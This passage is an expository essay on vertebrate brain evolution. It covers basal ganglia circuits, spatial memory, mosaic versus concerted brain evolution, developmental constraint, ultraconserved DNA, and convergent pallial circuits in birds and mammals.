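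### How the basal ganglia select an action

Cell types are only part of brain design. The basal ganglia provide the best evidence that a whole circuit has survived as well. In mammals the circuit works as follows:

1. At rest, the output nuclei of the basal ganglia fire constantly and inhibit the brain's movement centres.
2. The pallium and thalamus excite the striatum. Its projection neurons, which carry signals to the other nuclei, normally rest far below the voltage at which they fire, so weak input has little effect.
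3. In the direct pathway, active striatal neurons inhibit some of the output neurons. Those output neurons stop inhibiting their movement centre, and an action starts.
4. In the indirect pathway, other striatal neurons inhibit the external part of the globus pallidus. This part normally inhibits the subthalamic nucleus, which now becomes more active and excites the output nuclei. The movement centres receive more inhibition, and the action is less likely.

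We can find the net effect of each pathway by multiplying the signs of its connections, starting from the striatum, with a plus for excitation and a minus for inhibition:

direct pathway: (−) × (−) = +

indirect pathway: (−) × (−) × (+) × (−) = −

Dopamine promotes movement through both pathways. It makes direct-pathway neurons easier to excite, through D1 receptors, and indirect-pathway neurons harder to excite, through D2 receptors. When the dopamine neurons die, as in Parkinson's disease, movement becomes slow and hard to start.

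Lampreys seem to have the same circuit. Robertson, Huerta-Ocampo and colleagues (2012), in *The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey, Its Expression in the Striatum*, injected a tracer into one of the output nuclei and followed it back to 38 neurons in the striatum. None of the 38 had the D2 receptor, as we would expect if they belonged to the direct pathway. A drug that activates D2 receptors reduced the average firing rate of six striatal neurons from 6.4 to 3.6 impulses per second. Pérez-Fernández, Barandela and Jiménez-López (2021), in *The Dopaminergic Control of Movement*, review experiments in which a toxin that depletes dopamine made lampreys rigid, less active and slower to react, much like people with Parkinson's disease.

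| Feature | Lamprey | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect pathways | Both present | Both present |
| Output at rest | Constant inhibition of movement centres | Constant inhibition of movement centres |
| Internal and external globus pallidus | Intermingled, as in birds | Separate |
| Local neurons identified in the striatum | Two kinds | Seven kinds in mice |
| Actions under control | A few basic ones, such as swimming, posture and eye movements | Many more |

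Suryanarayana and colleagues think of the basal ganglia as a set of modules, each controlling one kind of action. In their view, evolution mostly added modules as animals acquired new movements, while each module kept working the same way.

However, the lamprey atlas complicates this comparison. The circuit studies placed the striatum just below the pallium. The atlas team found that the neurons there have the gene activity of part of the amygdala, whereas neurons with the markers of striatal projection cells lie in the neighbouring medial preoptic nucleus. If so, the circuit that researchers traced resembles the mammalian one but passes through a region with a different origin. The atlas does confirm that lampreys have striatal neurons and the dopamine neurons that go with them, so the basal ganglia are ancient either way. But whether the wiring matches in detail depends on which region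 is the striatum, and someone would have to trace the connections of the preoptic neurons to find out.

The circuit also contributes to the learning signal. In mammals, an outcome worse than expected excites the lateral habenula, a small structure next to the thalamus, and the habenula mainly inhibits dopamine neurons. An outcome better than expected has the opposite effect. Lampreys have the same connections. Their dopamine neurons respond more strongly when an approaching object moves faster, but Pérez-Fernández and colleagues say functional studies of reward are still needed.

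### Memory for places

Spatial memory is more clearly a part of intelligence than starting or stopping a movement, and it depends on the hippocampus in both mammals and birds. In 1982 Richard Morris and colleagues tested rats in a pool of cloudy water with a platform hidden just below the surface. Rats with damage to the hippocampus had great difficulty finding the platform, although they could swim to a visible one. David Sherry and Anthony Vaccarino reported in 1989 that chickadees, small birds that hide seeds, kept hiding them after hippocampal damage but did no better than chance at finding them again.

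Fernando Rodríguez, Cosme Salas and colleagues ran similar tests on goldfish in 2002. Goldfish with damage to the counterpart of the hippocampus, on the outer side of the pallium, could no longer use the layout of their surroundings to find a goal, but they could still follow a cue that marked it. Inheritance from a common ancestor seems more likely than convergent evolution to explain the similarity, because the region matches the hippocampus in both embryonic position and function, even though it is in a different place in the adult.

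Evidence also suggests that selection can act on the hippocampus. In *The functional adaptations of mammalian brain structures through a behavioural ecology lens*, Bertrand and Krubitzer (2025) mention research linking its size in birds to food hoarding, but warn against treating such correlations as causal.

The role of the hippocampus in spatial memory therefore probably goes back to the common ancestor of ray-finned fish and land vertebrates, more than 400 million years ago. The evidence doesn't show whether it goes back to the first vertebrates. The atlas team found that the neurons in what anatomists used to call the lamprey's "medial pallium" belong to a region next to the thalamus, not to the pallium, which rules out the obvious candidate for a lamprey hippocampus.

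### How the parts change in size

The second premise depends on how much brains have varied. The most obvious variation is in size, but a part can become larger simply because the whole brain did. Biologists handle this with allometry, the study of how one part grows in relation to the whole. A simple version of the relationship is:

log R = log a + k · log B

Here R is the volume of a brain region and B is the volume of the whole brain. If k is 1, the region always takes up the same share of the brain. If k is 1.2, a brain ten times as large has a region about 16 times as large, so the region's share grows by more than half even though the rule hasn't changed. The value of a is the region's size relative to what brain size alone would predict. If a changes, the region has grown or shrunk independently of brain size.

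In *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* (1995), Finlay and Darlington found that the size of a brain component was highly predictable from the size of the whole brain across 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores. They also found that mammals produce the neurons of different regions in much the same order, and that the regions whose neurons form late, such as the neocortex, are disproportionately large in larger brains.

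A simplified example shows why timing could have this effect. Suppose the precursor cells of one region double 10 times and those of another double 20 times. If development lasts a fifth longer, the first region gains two doublings and becomes four times as large, while the second gains four and becomes 16 times as large. A single change in timing would enlarge the whole brain and shift its proportions towards the regions that develop late. Finlay and Darlington concluded that selection for almost any ability would probably enlarge most of the brain together, which is known as the concerted model of brain evolution.

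Barton and Harvey (2000), in *Mosaic evolution of brain structure in mammals*, argued instead that individual parts of the brain evolve separately. After allowing for the size of the rest of the brain, they found that the neocortex was about five times as large in primates as in insectivores. They also found that structures with strong anatomical and functional links had evolved together, independently of other structures. Selection for better vision, for example, could enlarge both the visual cortex and the part of the thalamus that sends it signals without enlarging the rest of the brain.

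These findings conflict less than they seem to. The largest brains in such a sample can be thousands of times the size of the smallest, so a rule can account for nearly all the variation and still be wrong by a factor of five for a particular group. Whether a fivefold difference is a small deviation or a major evolutionary change depends on the question. Someone predicting the volume of a cerebellum can mostly ignore it, but it could matter a great deal to what a primate can do. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, the most recent study of these volumes, also includes carnivores, hoofed mammals and a manatee.

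Electric fish are an unusually good test because they evolved similar abilities several times. Weakly electric fish produce an electric field, and many use it to sense objects and communicate. Schumacher, Carlson and Carr (2022), in *Convergent mosaic brain evolution*, used X-ray scans to measure seven brain regions in 32 species, including fish from three lineages that had evolved electric organs separately. One pattern accounted for 92% of the variation in the regions' volumes, and it was almost perfectly correlated with total brain size. But the cerebellum was larger than brain size predicted in all three electric lineages. In the two lineages with an additional kind of electric sensor, the hindbrain and a midbrain region that processes electrical signals were also larger than predicted.

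Mormyroids, a group of African electric fish, have a particularly large cerebellum and a particularly large brain overall. South American electric fish also have an enlarged cerebellum but not such a large brain, so the enlargement can't simply be a by-product of brain size. Coincidence is also unlikely, since the enlargement happened three times. By contrast, the forebrain region that includes the pallium did not differ significantly in relative size between electric and non-electric fish.

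Breeding experiments show that populations also contain this kind of variation today. Researchers bred guppies for a larger telencephalon (the front part of the forebrain, which includes the pallium) and changed its size relative to the rest of the brain. This makes it hard to argue that development forces all parts of a fish's brain to grow together. According to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, fish with a larger telencephalon did better in several cognitive tests, and nobody has found that they have smaller guts or fewer offspring.

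Few researchers now defend either model alone, and *Brain shapes of large-bodied, flightless ratites* notes that studies have found both patterns within the same lineages. Researchers agree less on when each model applies. Bertrand and Krubitzer think the concerted model fits large groups, such as all mammals, while the mosaic model fits differences within smaller groups, such as squirrels. Schumacher and colleagues cite the opposite hypothesis, that mosaic changes in major regions are more common over larger evolutionary distances, when a lineage adopts a new way of life. Barton and Harvey's comparison of primates with insectivores fits this hypothesis better.

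Relative size can also mislead. Bertrand and Krubitzer describe fossil mammals that lived in the 20 million years or so after the dinosaurs went extinct. These mammals' olfactory bulbs shrank relative to the brain but not relative to the body, because the bulbs stayed about the same size while other parts of the brain, such as the neocortex, expanded. In early primates, however, the bulbs shrank relative to both, which suggests that smell did become less important.

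### Changes of layout

Enlarging one part of the brain, even into a giant cerebellum, doesn't change how the brain is arranged. To find out whether evolution also changed the arrangement, we have to look for new parts, lost parts and new connections between parts.

The brains of ray-finned fish depart from the common vertebrate plan in several ways. Many of these fish evolved a second relay to the pallium besides the thalamus. This relay, the preglomerular complex, carries information from the midbrain and may have a different embryonic origin from the thalamus. *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes* describes another sensory nucleus in wrasses and cichlids that exists in only some groups of fish and has no counterpart in land vertebrates. It sends its output almost exclusively to the inferior lobe, a structure at the base of the brain that is especially large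 in wrasses and cichlids. Teleosts, the broad group that includes both, also seem to have lost the direct connection from the lateral habenula to the dopamine neurons, although an indirect connection may remain.

The cerebellum kept changing after it appeared. It sends its output through clusters of neurons called the cerebellar nuclei. Lampreys have none, sharks and amphibians have one pair, reptiles and birds have two, and mammals have three. Zhu and colleagues describe the newer pairs as modified copies of an older one. The cerebellum itself may also have arisen through the copying of an existing part.

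The dorsal pallium changed even more when it became the mammalian neocortex. Bertrand and Krubitzer report that small-brained mammals such as rats have 15 to 20 distinct cortical areas, while humans may have as many as 300. Every mammal studied has a basic set of areas for vision, hearing, touch and movement, probably inherited from a common ancestor. The amount of cortex used for each sense then changed in different lineages. In the platypus, for example, most of the main touch area processes signals from the bill.

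"Experimentation" is a fair description of vertebrate brain evolution, but much of it involved changes in size, extra copies of existing parts and reorganisation within the pallium and cerebellum. The basic plan of the hindbrain, midbrain, hypothalamus, thalamus and basal ganglia is ancient, as are a simple pallium and the broad families of neurons. The cerebellum, myelin, the separate divisions of the pallium and the neocortex came later, so the premise of 500 million years of conservation does not apply to them. Later lineages changed some connections and added routes that bypass the ancient parts, but none of the vertebrates discussed here has replaced the basal ganglia or the midbrain.

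That is weaker evidence for the second premise than it first appears, because a lineage without basal ganglia would be missing today whether its embryos failed to develop or its adults were outcompeted. A structure can also persist when it has little function. Blind mole rats show no sign of using their primary visual cortex, yet anatomists can still identify it under the microscope.

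## Why a structure can last without being the best design

The argument's third premise is that the major brain structures lasted because they work well. We can't tell whether this is true from the absence of other layouts, because selection could have eliminated them or development could have kept them from arising.

### Selection, constraint and local optima

The premise assumes that natural selection preserved the brain's layout. On this account, mutations keep producing animals with slightly different brains, but those animals leave fewer offspring, so the old layout stays common.

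Under a developmental constraint, animals with the variant brain never appear. *Convergent occurrence of the developmental hourglass in plant and animal embryogenesis?* defines such a constraint as a developmental system's failure to produce certain variants because of how the system works. Biologists also use the term when a variant starts to form but kills the embryo. The zoologist Rupert Riedl called this internal selection, because it happens before the animal has to deal with the outside world. In both cases, we learn nothing about how well an adult with the variant brain would have managed.

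A structure can also last because it is a local optimum, meaning every small change makes it worse although a large change would make it better. In an invented example, animals with the present layout raise 10 young on average, those with a very different layout would raise 12, and those with anything in between would raise 8. Selection removes the intermediates, so the better layout never evolves.

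The vertebrate eye may be an example of a structure that has lasted without being the best design. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, which causes a blind spot. In octopus eyes, the fibres run behind these cells, so there is no blind spot. Some biologists think the vertebrate arrangement has compensating advantages. It is about as old as the vertebrate brain, but few people would cite its age as evidence that it is the best way to build an eye.

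Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, accused evolutionary biologists of neglecting such possibilities. In their view, biologists split an organism into separate traits and made up a story about what each one was for. If a trait looked imperfect, they explained it as a trade-off with some other adaptation, so nothing could count against the approach. The spandrels in the title are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. Any dome on arches has them, but the mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had wanted the spaces for the mosaics.

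*The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox* (Queller, 1995) parodied the essay and criticised it as rhetoric. The essay's warning is still a good one, but it applies to constraints too. A story about what an embryo could never have done is as easy to make up as one about what a trait is for, so both need evidence.

### Why early developmental genes are hard to change

The gene Arx helps to build the forebrain. Male mice without it die within two days of birth, with small brains and abnormalities of the testes and pancreas (Elnitski and Ovcharenko, 2018, *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned*). Geneticists call it pleiotropy when one gene affects several traits. A mutation that improved the forebrain by changing the Arx protein could therefore damage the testes or pancreas. This risk is smaller for mutations in the stretches of DNA that switch a gene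 on, because different stretches act in different tissues.

Riedl had a more general idea, which he called burden. Schmitt (2026), in *Form and Law*, explains that the burden of a feature is the number of later developmental decisions, or of other features, that depend on it. Riedl even proposed a formula for how long a feature stays fixed (F) given its burden (B):

F ≈ 10⁶ × B^(2/3)

Schmitt illustrates Riedl's way of arguing with a formula in which a feature with a thousand times the burden of another would stay fixed for about a hundred times as long. Schmitt doesn't vouch for the formula, so there is little reason to rely on its exact exponent.

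The usual example of burden is the notochord, a rod that runs along the back of the embryo. It supports the body in primitive relatives of vertebrates, but in many vertebrates the spine has taken over that job completely. All vertebrate embryos still build a notochord because it releases a protein called Sonic hedgehog that neighbouring tissues need, including the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Some tailless sea squirts, which are distant relatives of vertebrates, do cut the notochord's development short, and they have also lost their tail muscles and pigmented sense organs.

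Fujimoto, Yamanaka and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring potential effects of the developmental burden associated with the vertebrate notochord*, looked for signs of burden in chicken and turtle embryos. The notochord's gene activity differed between the two species about as much as the neural tube's, or more. If burden had kept the notochord from changing, its gene activity should have differed less than that of the tissues around it. Only the genes of the Sonic hedgehog pathway were somewhat better conserved. The proportion of them with similar activity in both species was 1.4 times the proportion for genes in general. Burden may therefore preserve the signal that other tissues need while the rest of the structure changes. By the same reasoning, a brain region could be indispensable to the embryo even if its adult circuit can change.

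Davidson and Erwin (2006), in *Gene Regulatory Networks and the Evolution of Animal Body Plans*, traced the resistance to change to particular groups of genes. Genes that control development switch one another on and off in large networks. Within these networks are what they called kernels, small circuits of genes that mark out where a body part will form. Each gene in a kernel needs input from several of the others, so losing any one disables the whole circuit and probably prevents the body part from forming. Sea urchins and starfish share a kernel for the gut that has stayed the same for about half a billion years. Davidson and Erwin argued that once a kernel existed, evolution could add to it but not rewire it.

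They expected changes at the edges of the network to be much easier. The size of a body part, for example, may depend on a single link between a gene that lays out the part and the genes that control cell division. This fits the history of vertebrate brains, whose parts have changed size far more often than position.

There are two problems with using kernels to explain the brain's layout. Davidson and Erwin only predicted kernels for the nervous system, including one for dividing up the hindbrain, and had not worked any out. Kernels also don't seem to guarantee a layout. Flies and vertebrates share what looks like a kernel for the heart, yet their hearts are built very differently. If brain kernels work the same way, they would explain why every vertebrate has a midbrain, but not why midbrain circuits are so alike.

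### Testing constraint in embryos

If constraint preserved the layout, we would expect embryos to be especially resistant to change when the layout forms. Vertebrate embryos do resemble one another most in the middle of development and less before and after, a pattern biologists call the hourglass. *A cellular basis for the hourglass pattern in vertebrate embryogenesis* followed individual cell types in mouse and zebrafish embryos and found two peaks of similarity. One is at the start of neurulation, when the neural tube forms, and the other is at the start of the pharyngula stage, when the basic body plan becomes visible.

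There is only poor evidence that the middle stages of development have been conserved because disturbing them kills the embryo. Zeng and Irie (2026), in *Internalized Evolutionary Inertia on Body Plan Evolution*, review an experiment in which researchers exposed zebrafish, frog and chicken embryos to harmful conditions and mutations at different stages. Deaths peaked before the middle stages, around gastrulation, when the embryo first sorts its cells into layers. The researchers used only one severe level of disturbance and didn't track how well the survivors bred, so they may have missed milder harm. But Roux and Robinson-Rechavi (2008), in *Developmental Constraints on Vertebrate Genome Evolution*, also found that disabling a gene in zebrafish or mice tended to do more damage if the gene was active early in development.

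Zeng and Irie describe better evidence for constraint, from experiments on a roundworm. Researchers let mutations accumulate in separate lines of worms while removing most of the effect of selection. Gene activity still varied least between the lines in the middle of development. Selection can't easily explain this, so the middle stages probably produce less variation. Gene activity also differed least at these stages among highly inbred siblings of medaka, a small Japanese fish, even though they were raised in identical conditions and had almost no new mutations. Genes that are active at many stages are also especially common in the middle of vertebrate development, as we would expect if pleiotropy makes the middle stages hard to change.

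However, Zeng and Irie doubt that this kind of stability could hold a body plan in place for hundreds of millions of years. A genome can change in an enormous number of ways, and theoretical work suggests that this usually leaves some path around a bad intermediate. Development itself also evolves, so a variant that is impossible for one ancestor may be possible for its descendants. The stability may also be a result of the conservation rather than its cause, if selection spent a long time favouring embryos that reliably built the same body. Nobody can run these experiments on the embryos of the first vertebrates.

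This is the best objection to the idea that constraint alone explains why a structure lasts. It is mostly theoretical, though, and it is about whether an evolutionary path to a better design exists, not how long a lineage would take to find it.

Burden also applies to the adult brain. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that the cortex controls behaviour indirectly, by sending signals from its layer 5 to older movement centres beneath it. A mutation that removed those centres would cut the cortex off from much of the body, however good the cortex was. The older circuits are essential because newer ones evolved to work through them, but that isn't evidence that an engineer starting afresh would include them.

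### How much conservation should change our minds

We can put the problem as a calculation. Suppose conservation is 90% likely if the shared layout is functionally the best one, and 80% likely if development merely forbids change. Both numbers are invented. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds that the layout is the best one:

new odds = old odds × (0.90 / 0.80) = old odds × 1.125

The 1.125 is called the likelihood ratio. Someone who started at 50% should move only to about 53%, because the evidence was almost equally likely under both explanations.

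A defender of the premise could dispute the 80%. If Zeng and Irie are right that embryonic development eventually evolves past most obstacles, a layout held in place only by development should have changed somewhere in 500 million years. Lowering the 80% to 30% reduces the ratio to 3, which takes the undecided person to 75%. The argument's strength therefore depends less on how old the layout is than on how long developmental constraints can last, which nobody has measured for the brain.

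Finding two lineages that reached the same circuit separately, from different starting points, would be stronger evidence that the circuit is the best way to do the job. Birds and mammals may be such a case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a finding is 30% likely if the circuit is the best design and 5% likely if it lasts only because development prevents change. The finding is then six times as likely under the first explanation, which would move the person who was at 53% to 87%.

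But the starting points have to be really different. Two lineages that inherited the same cell types and developmental genes might arrive at the same circuit because it was the easiest one to build from those materials. If this possibility raises the 5% to 15%, the ratio drops to 2 and the person ends up at only 69%.

### Why a thousand species are not a thousand tests

Tens of thousands of living species have the basic vertebrate layout, but they shouldn't each be counted as a separate success for it. If we treated just 1,000 of them as independent observations, each with the ratio of 1.125, we would raise 1.125 to the power of 1,000 and get odds of more than 10⁵¹ to 1 that the layout is the best one.

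Vertebrate species shouldn't be counted as separate evidence that their shared brain layout is the best design, because they didn't arrive at it separately. Zhu and colleagues concluded that most families of brain cells arose once, in the ancestors of all living vertebrates, and that later species kept them. If a thousand students copy an answer from one classmate, their agreement adds almost no evidence that it is right. Biologists who compare species therefore try to count separate evolutionary changes instead of species.

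The species still provide some evidence, since each lineage had its own opportunities to lose the layout. Suppose the layout made no difference to survival and each of 1,000 separate lineages had a 1% chance of losing it. The chance that all of them would keep it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Real lineages share much of their history, so the true number of opportunities is smaller than the number of species. Widespread conservation is therefore good evidence that the layout isn't both useless and easy to change. It doesn't help us tell whether the layout is useful or just hard to change, because nearly every lineage would keep it either way.

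### The parallel with ultraconserved DNA

Geneticists have faced the same question about DNA, and they can delete a conserved sequence to see what happens. The human genome contains 481 stretches of at least 200 letters that are identical in humans, mice and rats, although the human and rodent lineages split about 80 million years ago. Many of these ultraconserved elements are enhancers, which switch on a nearby gene in a particular tissue.

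These stretches do mutate, but selection apparently removes most of the mutations before they spread. *Ultraconserved enhancer function does not require perfect sequence conservation* (Snetkova, Ypsilanti and colleagues, 2021) summarises studies of thousands of human genomes, which found rare variants in these stretches about as often as elsewhere but few common ones. Their conservation is therefore not explained by a low mutation rate, which would be the equivalent of a developmental constraint.

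This made the first deletion experiment a surprise. In *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice* (2007), Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues deleted four elements, one at a time. They chose enhancers close to important genes to maximize the chance of seeing harm. All four lines of mice were viable and fertile, with normal litters and weight. Two of the 102 mice examined from one line had a single kidney, which may have been a coincidence. The team concluded that extreme conservation doesn't necessarily mean an animal needs the sequence to live.

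They also warned that the harm might not show up in a laboratory. The survival test followed 16 mice from each line for 25 weeks, with unlimited food and no predators. No test of that size would detect a deletion that reduced an animal's number of offspring by 1%. Yet if half of a large wild population carried such a deletion, that share would fall to less than 1% after 500 generations, according to a simple calculation that ignores chance.

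Dickel, Ypsilanti and colleagues (2018), in *Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development*, then looked more closely at mice without one or two of the ultraconserved enhancers near Arx. These mice were viable and fertile too, but nearly all had neurological or growth abnormalities. Elnitski and Ovcharenko report that body mass fell by up to 15% during development in some lines, and that one kind of neuron that uses the messenger acetylcholine fell by 62%. Some mice had an abnormal hippocampus. *Further Delineation of Duplications of ARX Locus Detected in Male Patients* adds that deleting two particular enhancers together did more harm than deleting either alone, which suggests that each partly compensates for the loss of the other.

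So the conserved DNA was useful, but Snetkova and colleagues found that its usefulness didn't explain how strictly it was conserved. They introduced mutations into 23 ultraconserved enhancers and tested the altered versions in mouse embryos. For 19 of the 23, at least one altered version still worked normally. They also replaced one of the Arx enhancers in living mice with versions in which 5% of the ultraconserved letters had changed. One version didn't affect the density of the type of neuron they counted, while another increased it by 21%. The letters clearly differ in importance, yet evolution preserved all of them. Snetkova and colleagues suspect that the enhancers have other, undiscovered functions.

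This gives some support to the modest form of the premise about brains. A structure that has lasted this long is probably useful, even if a caged animal seems to manage without it. But it is also a reason for caution about the stronger form, since the known job of a conserved structure may not require all of its details. The basal ganglia may have lasted because they select actions well, but other arrangements might also select actions well. The comparison with DNA is limited, because any letter of DNA can mutate, whereas nobody knows how many alternative brain layouts a vertebrate embryo could produce.

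### The reply from cave fish

People who defend the premise can point out that useless structures tend to decay. Once a structure stops affecting how many offspring an animal leaves, selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it. The best-known case is the Mexican tetra, a small river fish. Populations that moved into dark caves lost their eyes more than once, while those in the rivers can still see. The loss took a few million years at most, a tiny fraction of the vertebrate brain's history. If the midbrain or the basal ganglia did nothing, some lineage should have lost them long ago.

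This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it doesn't go far.

A lasting structure may be useful only in the embryo, as the notochord is in many vertebrates. Cave fish embryos still begin to form eyes, which later degenerate, so the early steps of eye development have outlasted the working eye. Showing that a structure has some use also falls well short of showing that it is better than the alternatives. The vertebrate retina, for example, is in constant use despite its blind spot.

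### Observations that would favour function over constraint

Some observations would be strong evidence that a brain layout lasted because it works well, and not only because development prevented it from changing. Such evidence exists for parts of the brain, but it is patchy.

| Observation | Evidence from brains |
|---|---|
| Separate lineages reach the same arrangement | Possibly the sensory circuits of birds and mammals. The basal ganglia seem to have a single origin |
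| Embryos can build a different arrangement, but the adults do worse | Embryos can grow an extra cerebellum in the wrong place. This doesn't tell us how an adult would do with one |
| Mutations that alter the structure keep arising but stay rare | Good evidence for DNA that regulates brain genes, but not for the layout itself |
| The structure stays the same while the genes that build it change | Mixed |
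| The structure disappears when its job does | Mixed: adult cave fish lost their eyes, but their embryos still begin to form them |

The fourth observation is called developmental system drift, and *Evolution and Developmental System Drift in the Endoderm Gene Regulatory Network* discusses it in the gut tissue of roundworms. If the genes behind a structure have changed and the structure hasn't, unchanged genes can't have preserved it. Puelles and Garcia-Calero think developmental genes and signals all change at least partly over long periods while the brain's plan persists, but they still attribute the persistence of body plans mainly to causes inside the genome. Zhu and colleagues' comparison fits constraint somewhat better, because many families of brain cells have kept the same core regulatory genes since before lampreys branched off.

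Cases of independent evolution are better evidence about the size of brain regions than about their layout. The three electric fish lineages each evolved an enlarged cerebellum, but no similar set of cases exists for the position of the cerebellum or the existence of a midbrain.

The most useful missing evidence would come from adult vertebrates with a different brain layout. The extra cerebellum had normal internal organisation, so some rearrangements can develop, at least when an experimenter supplies the signal. If animals with such a rearrangement could grow up and learn as well as others, the third premise would be doubtful for that part of the brain. If they grew up healthy but learned poorly, that would support the premise directly, which conservation alone can't do.

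## Similar intelligence in birds and mammals with different forebrains

Birds come close to supplying that missing experimental evidence, because evolution has given crows a forebrain very unlike an ape's. If crows learn and solve problems about as well as apes, intelligence doesn't need whatever apes have and crows lack. Any features that both lineages evolved separately are better evidence of what intelligence needs than features they inherited from a common ancestor.

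### Tests that both birds and apes have taken

In one test of self-control, an animal first learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to resist reaching straight for the food it can see through the side. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues reported results for 36 species, and great apes did best. Two years later Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the test to three species in the crow family. Ravens succeeded on every trial, jackdaws on 97% and New Caledonian crows on 92%, about as well as the apes.

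Parrots do not fit the pattern. Four species did markedly worse than the crows when Kabadayi's group tested them in 2017, although they improved with practice. Either parrots have less self-control than crows, or the tube test is a poor way to measure it.

Other experiments tested planning. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to get food out of a device with a tool. They then blocked the device, put out suitable and useless tools, and moved the apes to another room. The apes often took a suitable tool and brought it back when the device was working again, in one case 14 hours later. Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran a comparable test on five ravens in 2017. The ravens learned to open a box with a particular stone, and the experimenters took the box away. When later allowed to pick one object from a tray, the birds usually picked the stone, even when the box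 did not come back until 17 hours later.

Critics replied that the ravens had already learned to connect the stone with food, so they might have picked it without thinking about the future. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simple computer model of learning by association could produce similar choices. But the apes had also used their tools to get food before the test, so the objection gives us reason to doubt that either animal plans as humans do, without suggesting that apes did better than ravens.

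Parrots do well with tools. Some wild chimpanzees bring two tools to a termite nest, a stout stick to open it and a flexible one to fish out the insects. Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and colleagues gave Goffin's cockatoos a similar problem in 2023. A cashew lay in a box behind a paper membrane, and a bird needed a short pointed stick to pierce the membrane and a longer flexible one to reach the nut. Most of the ten birds worked this out by themselves. Some also learned to carry both tools to the box at once, mainly when the membrane was there.

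Onur Güntürkün, who studies bird brains at Ruhr University Bochum, says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* that a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Birds pack their neurons much more densely, so the gap in neuron number is smaller than the gap in weight. His comparison is still probably too generous as a general claim, because these tests cover a few skills in small groups of animals, and researchers chose the bird species because they already seemed clever. But this section relies only on the weaker claim that some birds solve problems with a flexibility that few mammals match, and there is good evidence for that.

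### A similar circuit in layers and in clusters

Harvey Karten first noticed that sound passes through a bird's pallium along a chain of neurons much like the one in a mammal's cortex. Birds also have a similar chain that carries visual information through the dorsal ventricular ridge, and another that runs through the hyperpallium.

| Station | Mammal's neocortex | Bird's ridge (vision) | Bird's hyperpallium |
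|---|---|---|---|
| Receives input from the thalamus | Layer 4 | Entopallium, a cluster in the nidopallium | Intercalated part |
| Combines information | Layers 2 and 3 | Upper nidopallium | Intermediate and densocellular parts |
| Sends output beyond the pallium | Layers 5 and 6 | Arcopallium | Apical part |

*A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (Stacho, Herold and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed picture of how these stations connect. The team passed polarised light through slices of pigeon and barn owl brain to show the direction of nerve fibres, then traced individual connections with dyes. In the sensory areas, the fibres crossed at right angles. One set linked the stations into narrow columns, repeated side by side across the region. The other set connected neighbouring columns and ran on to areas for association and movement. A mammal's cortex has the same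 general arrangement, so the bird's clusters may be less disorderly than they look under an ordinary microscope.

Other anatomists think the resemblance is looser. A mammal's cortical layers lie across the fibres that guide young neurons outwards in the embryo. *From sauropsids to mammals and back* points out that the layers of the hyperpallium mostly run parallel to those fibres, so they are layers in a different sense. The three-station chain is also a simplification. In the ridge, the mesopallium receives signals from both the entopallium and the upper nidopallium and passes them to the arcopallium. The mesopallium comes from a different part of the embryo than the rest of the chain and has no obvious equivalent in the standard circuit of the neocortex.

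These criticisms don't refute the basic observation. They mostly concern whether the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had the circuit, which adult anatomy alone can't settle.

### When the neurons of the circuit form

Three studies in *Science* in February 2025 addressed that question with new methods. They weren't fully independent, because Fernando García-Moreno helped lead two of them. All three used chickens, not crows or parrots, so they can explain what bird brains have in common but not why some birds are cleverer than others.

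In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues worked out when each station forms. They injected embryos with a chemical that dividing cells take up into their DNA. Neurons don't divide, so those that form soon after the injection keep the chemical as a label. The team injected different embryos on different days and used the locations of the labelled neurons to reconstruct the order in which the stations formed.

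In mice, output neurons form before input neurons, and the neurons that combine information form last. In the chick's visual ridge, input neurons are among the first to form, and the last neurons to form at that level don't join the circuit. In the chick's hyperpallium, neurons that form on the same day go to all three parts of the circuit. This is more surprising, because the hyperpallium grows from the same part of the embryo as the neocortex and should be more likely to share its developmental programme. In geckos, output neurons form first in the dorsal cortex, as in mice, and input neurons form first in the ridge, as in chicks, though these results come from only eight embryos.

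Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that the circuits evolved separately, because circuits inherited from one ancestor should be built in the same way. They had some reason to expect this, since García-Moreno's group used the same technique on the cerebellum and found that its neurons formed in nearly the same order in several species of mammals, birds and reptiles.

However, their data also weaken this reasoning, because most neurons in the chick's main auditory area form late, unlike those in the visual circuit next to it. If a different schedule ruled out common descent, these two circuits would have to have evolved separately, even though they have much the same plan. Timing can apparently change while a circuit's plan stays the same, so the case for separate evolution depends more on which part of the embryo the neurons come from and which genes they use.

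The team also simulated growing networks with random connections, adding neurons in the order observed in each species. The observed orders generally scored higher than shuffled ones on a measure of how random a network's connections are. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues take this as a sign that similar demands shaped both circuits. The result adds little, because the simulated networks didn't learn or perceive anything.

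### Which neurons birds and mammals share

The most complete survey of cell types is *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, by Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues. They sequenced the RNA of 91,829 cells from the pallium of adult chickens and 142,429 from embryos at eight stages, and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. They used three matching methods and looked for matches on which the methods agreed, because any one method can mislead.

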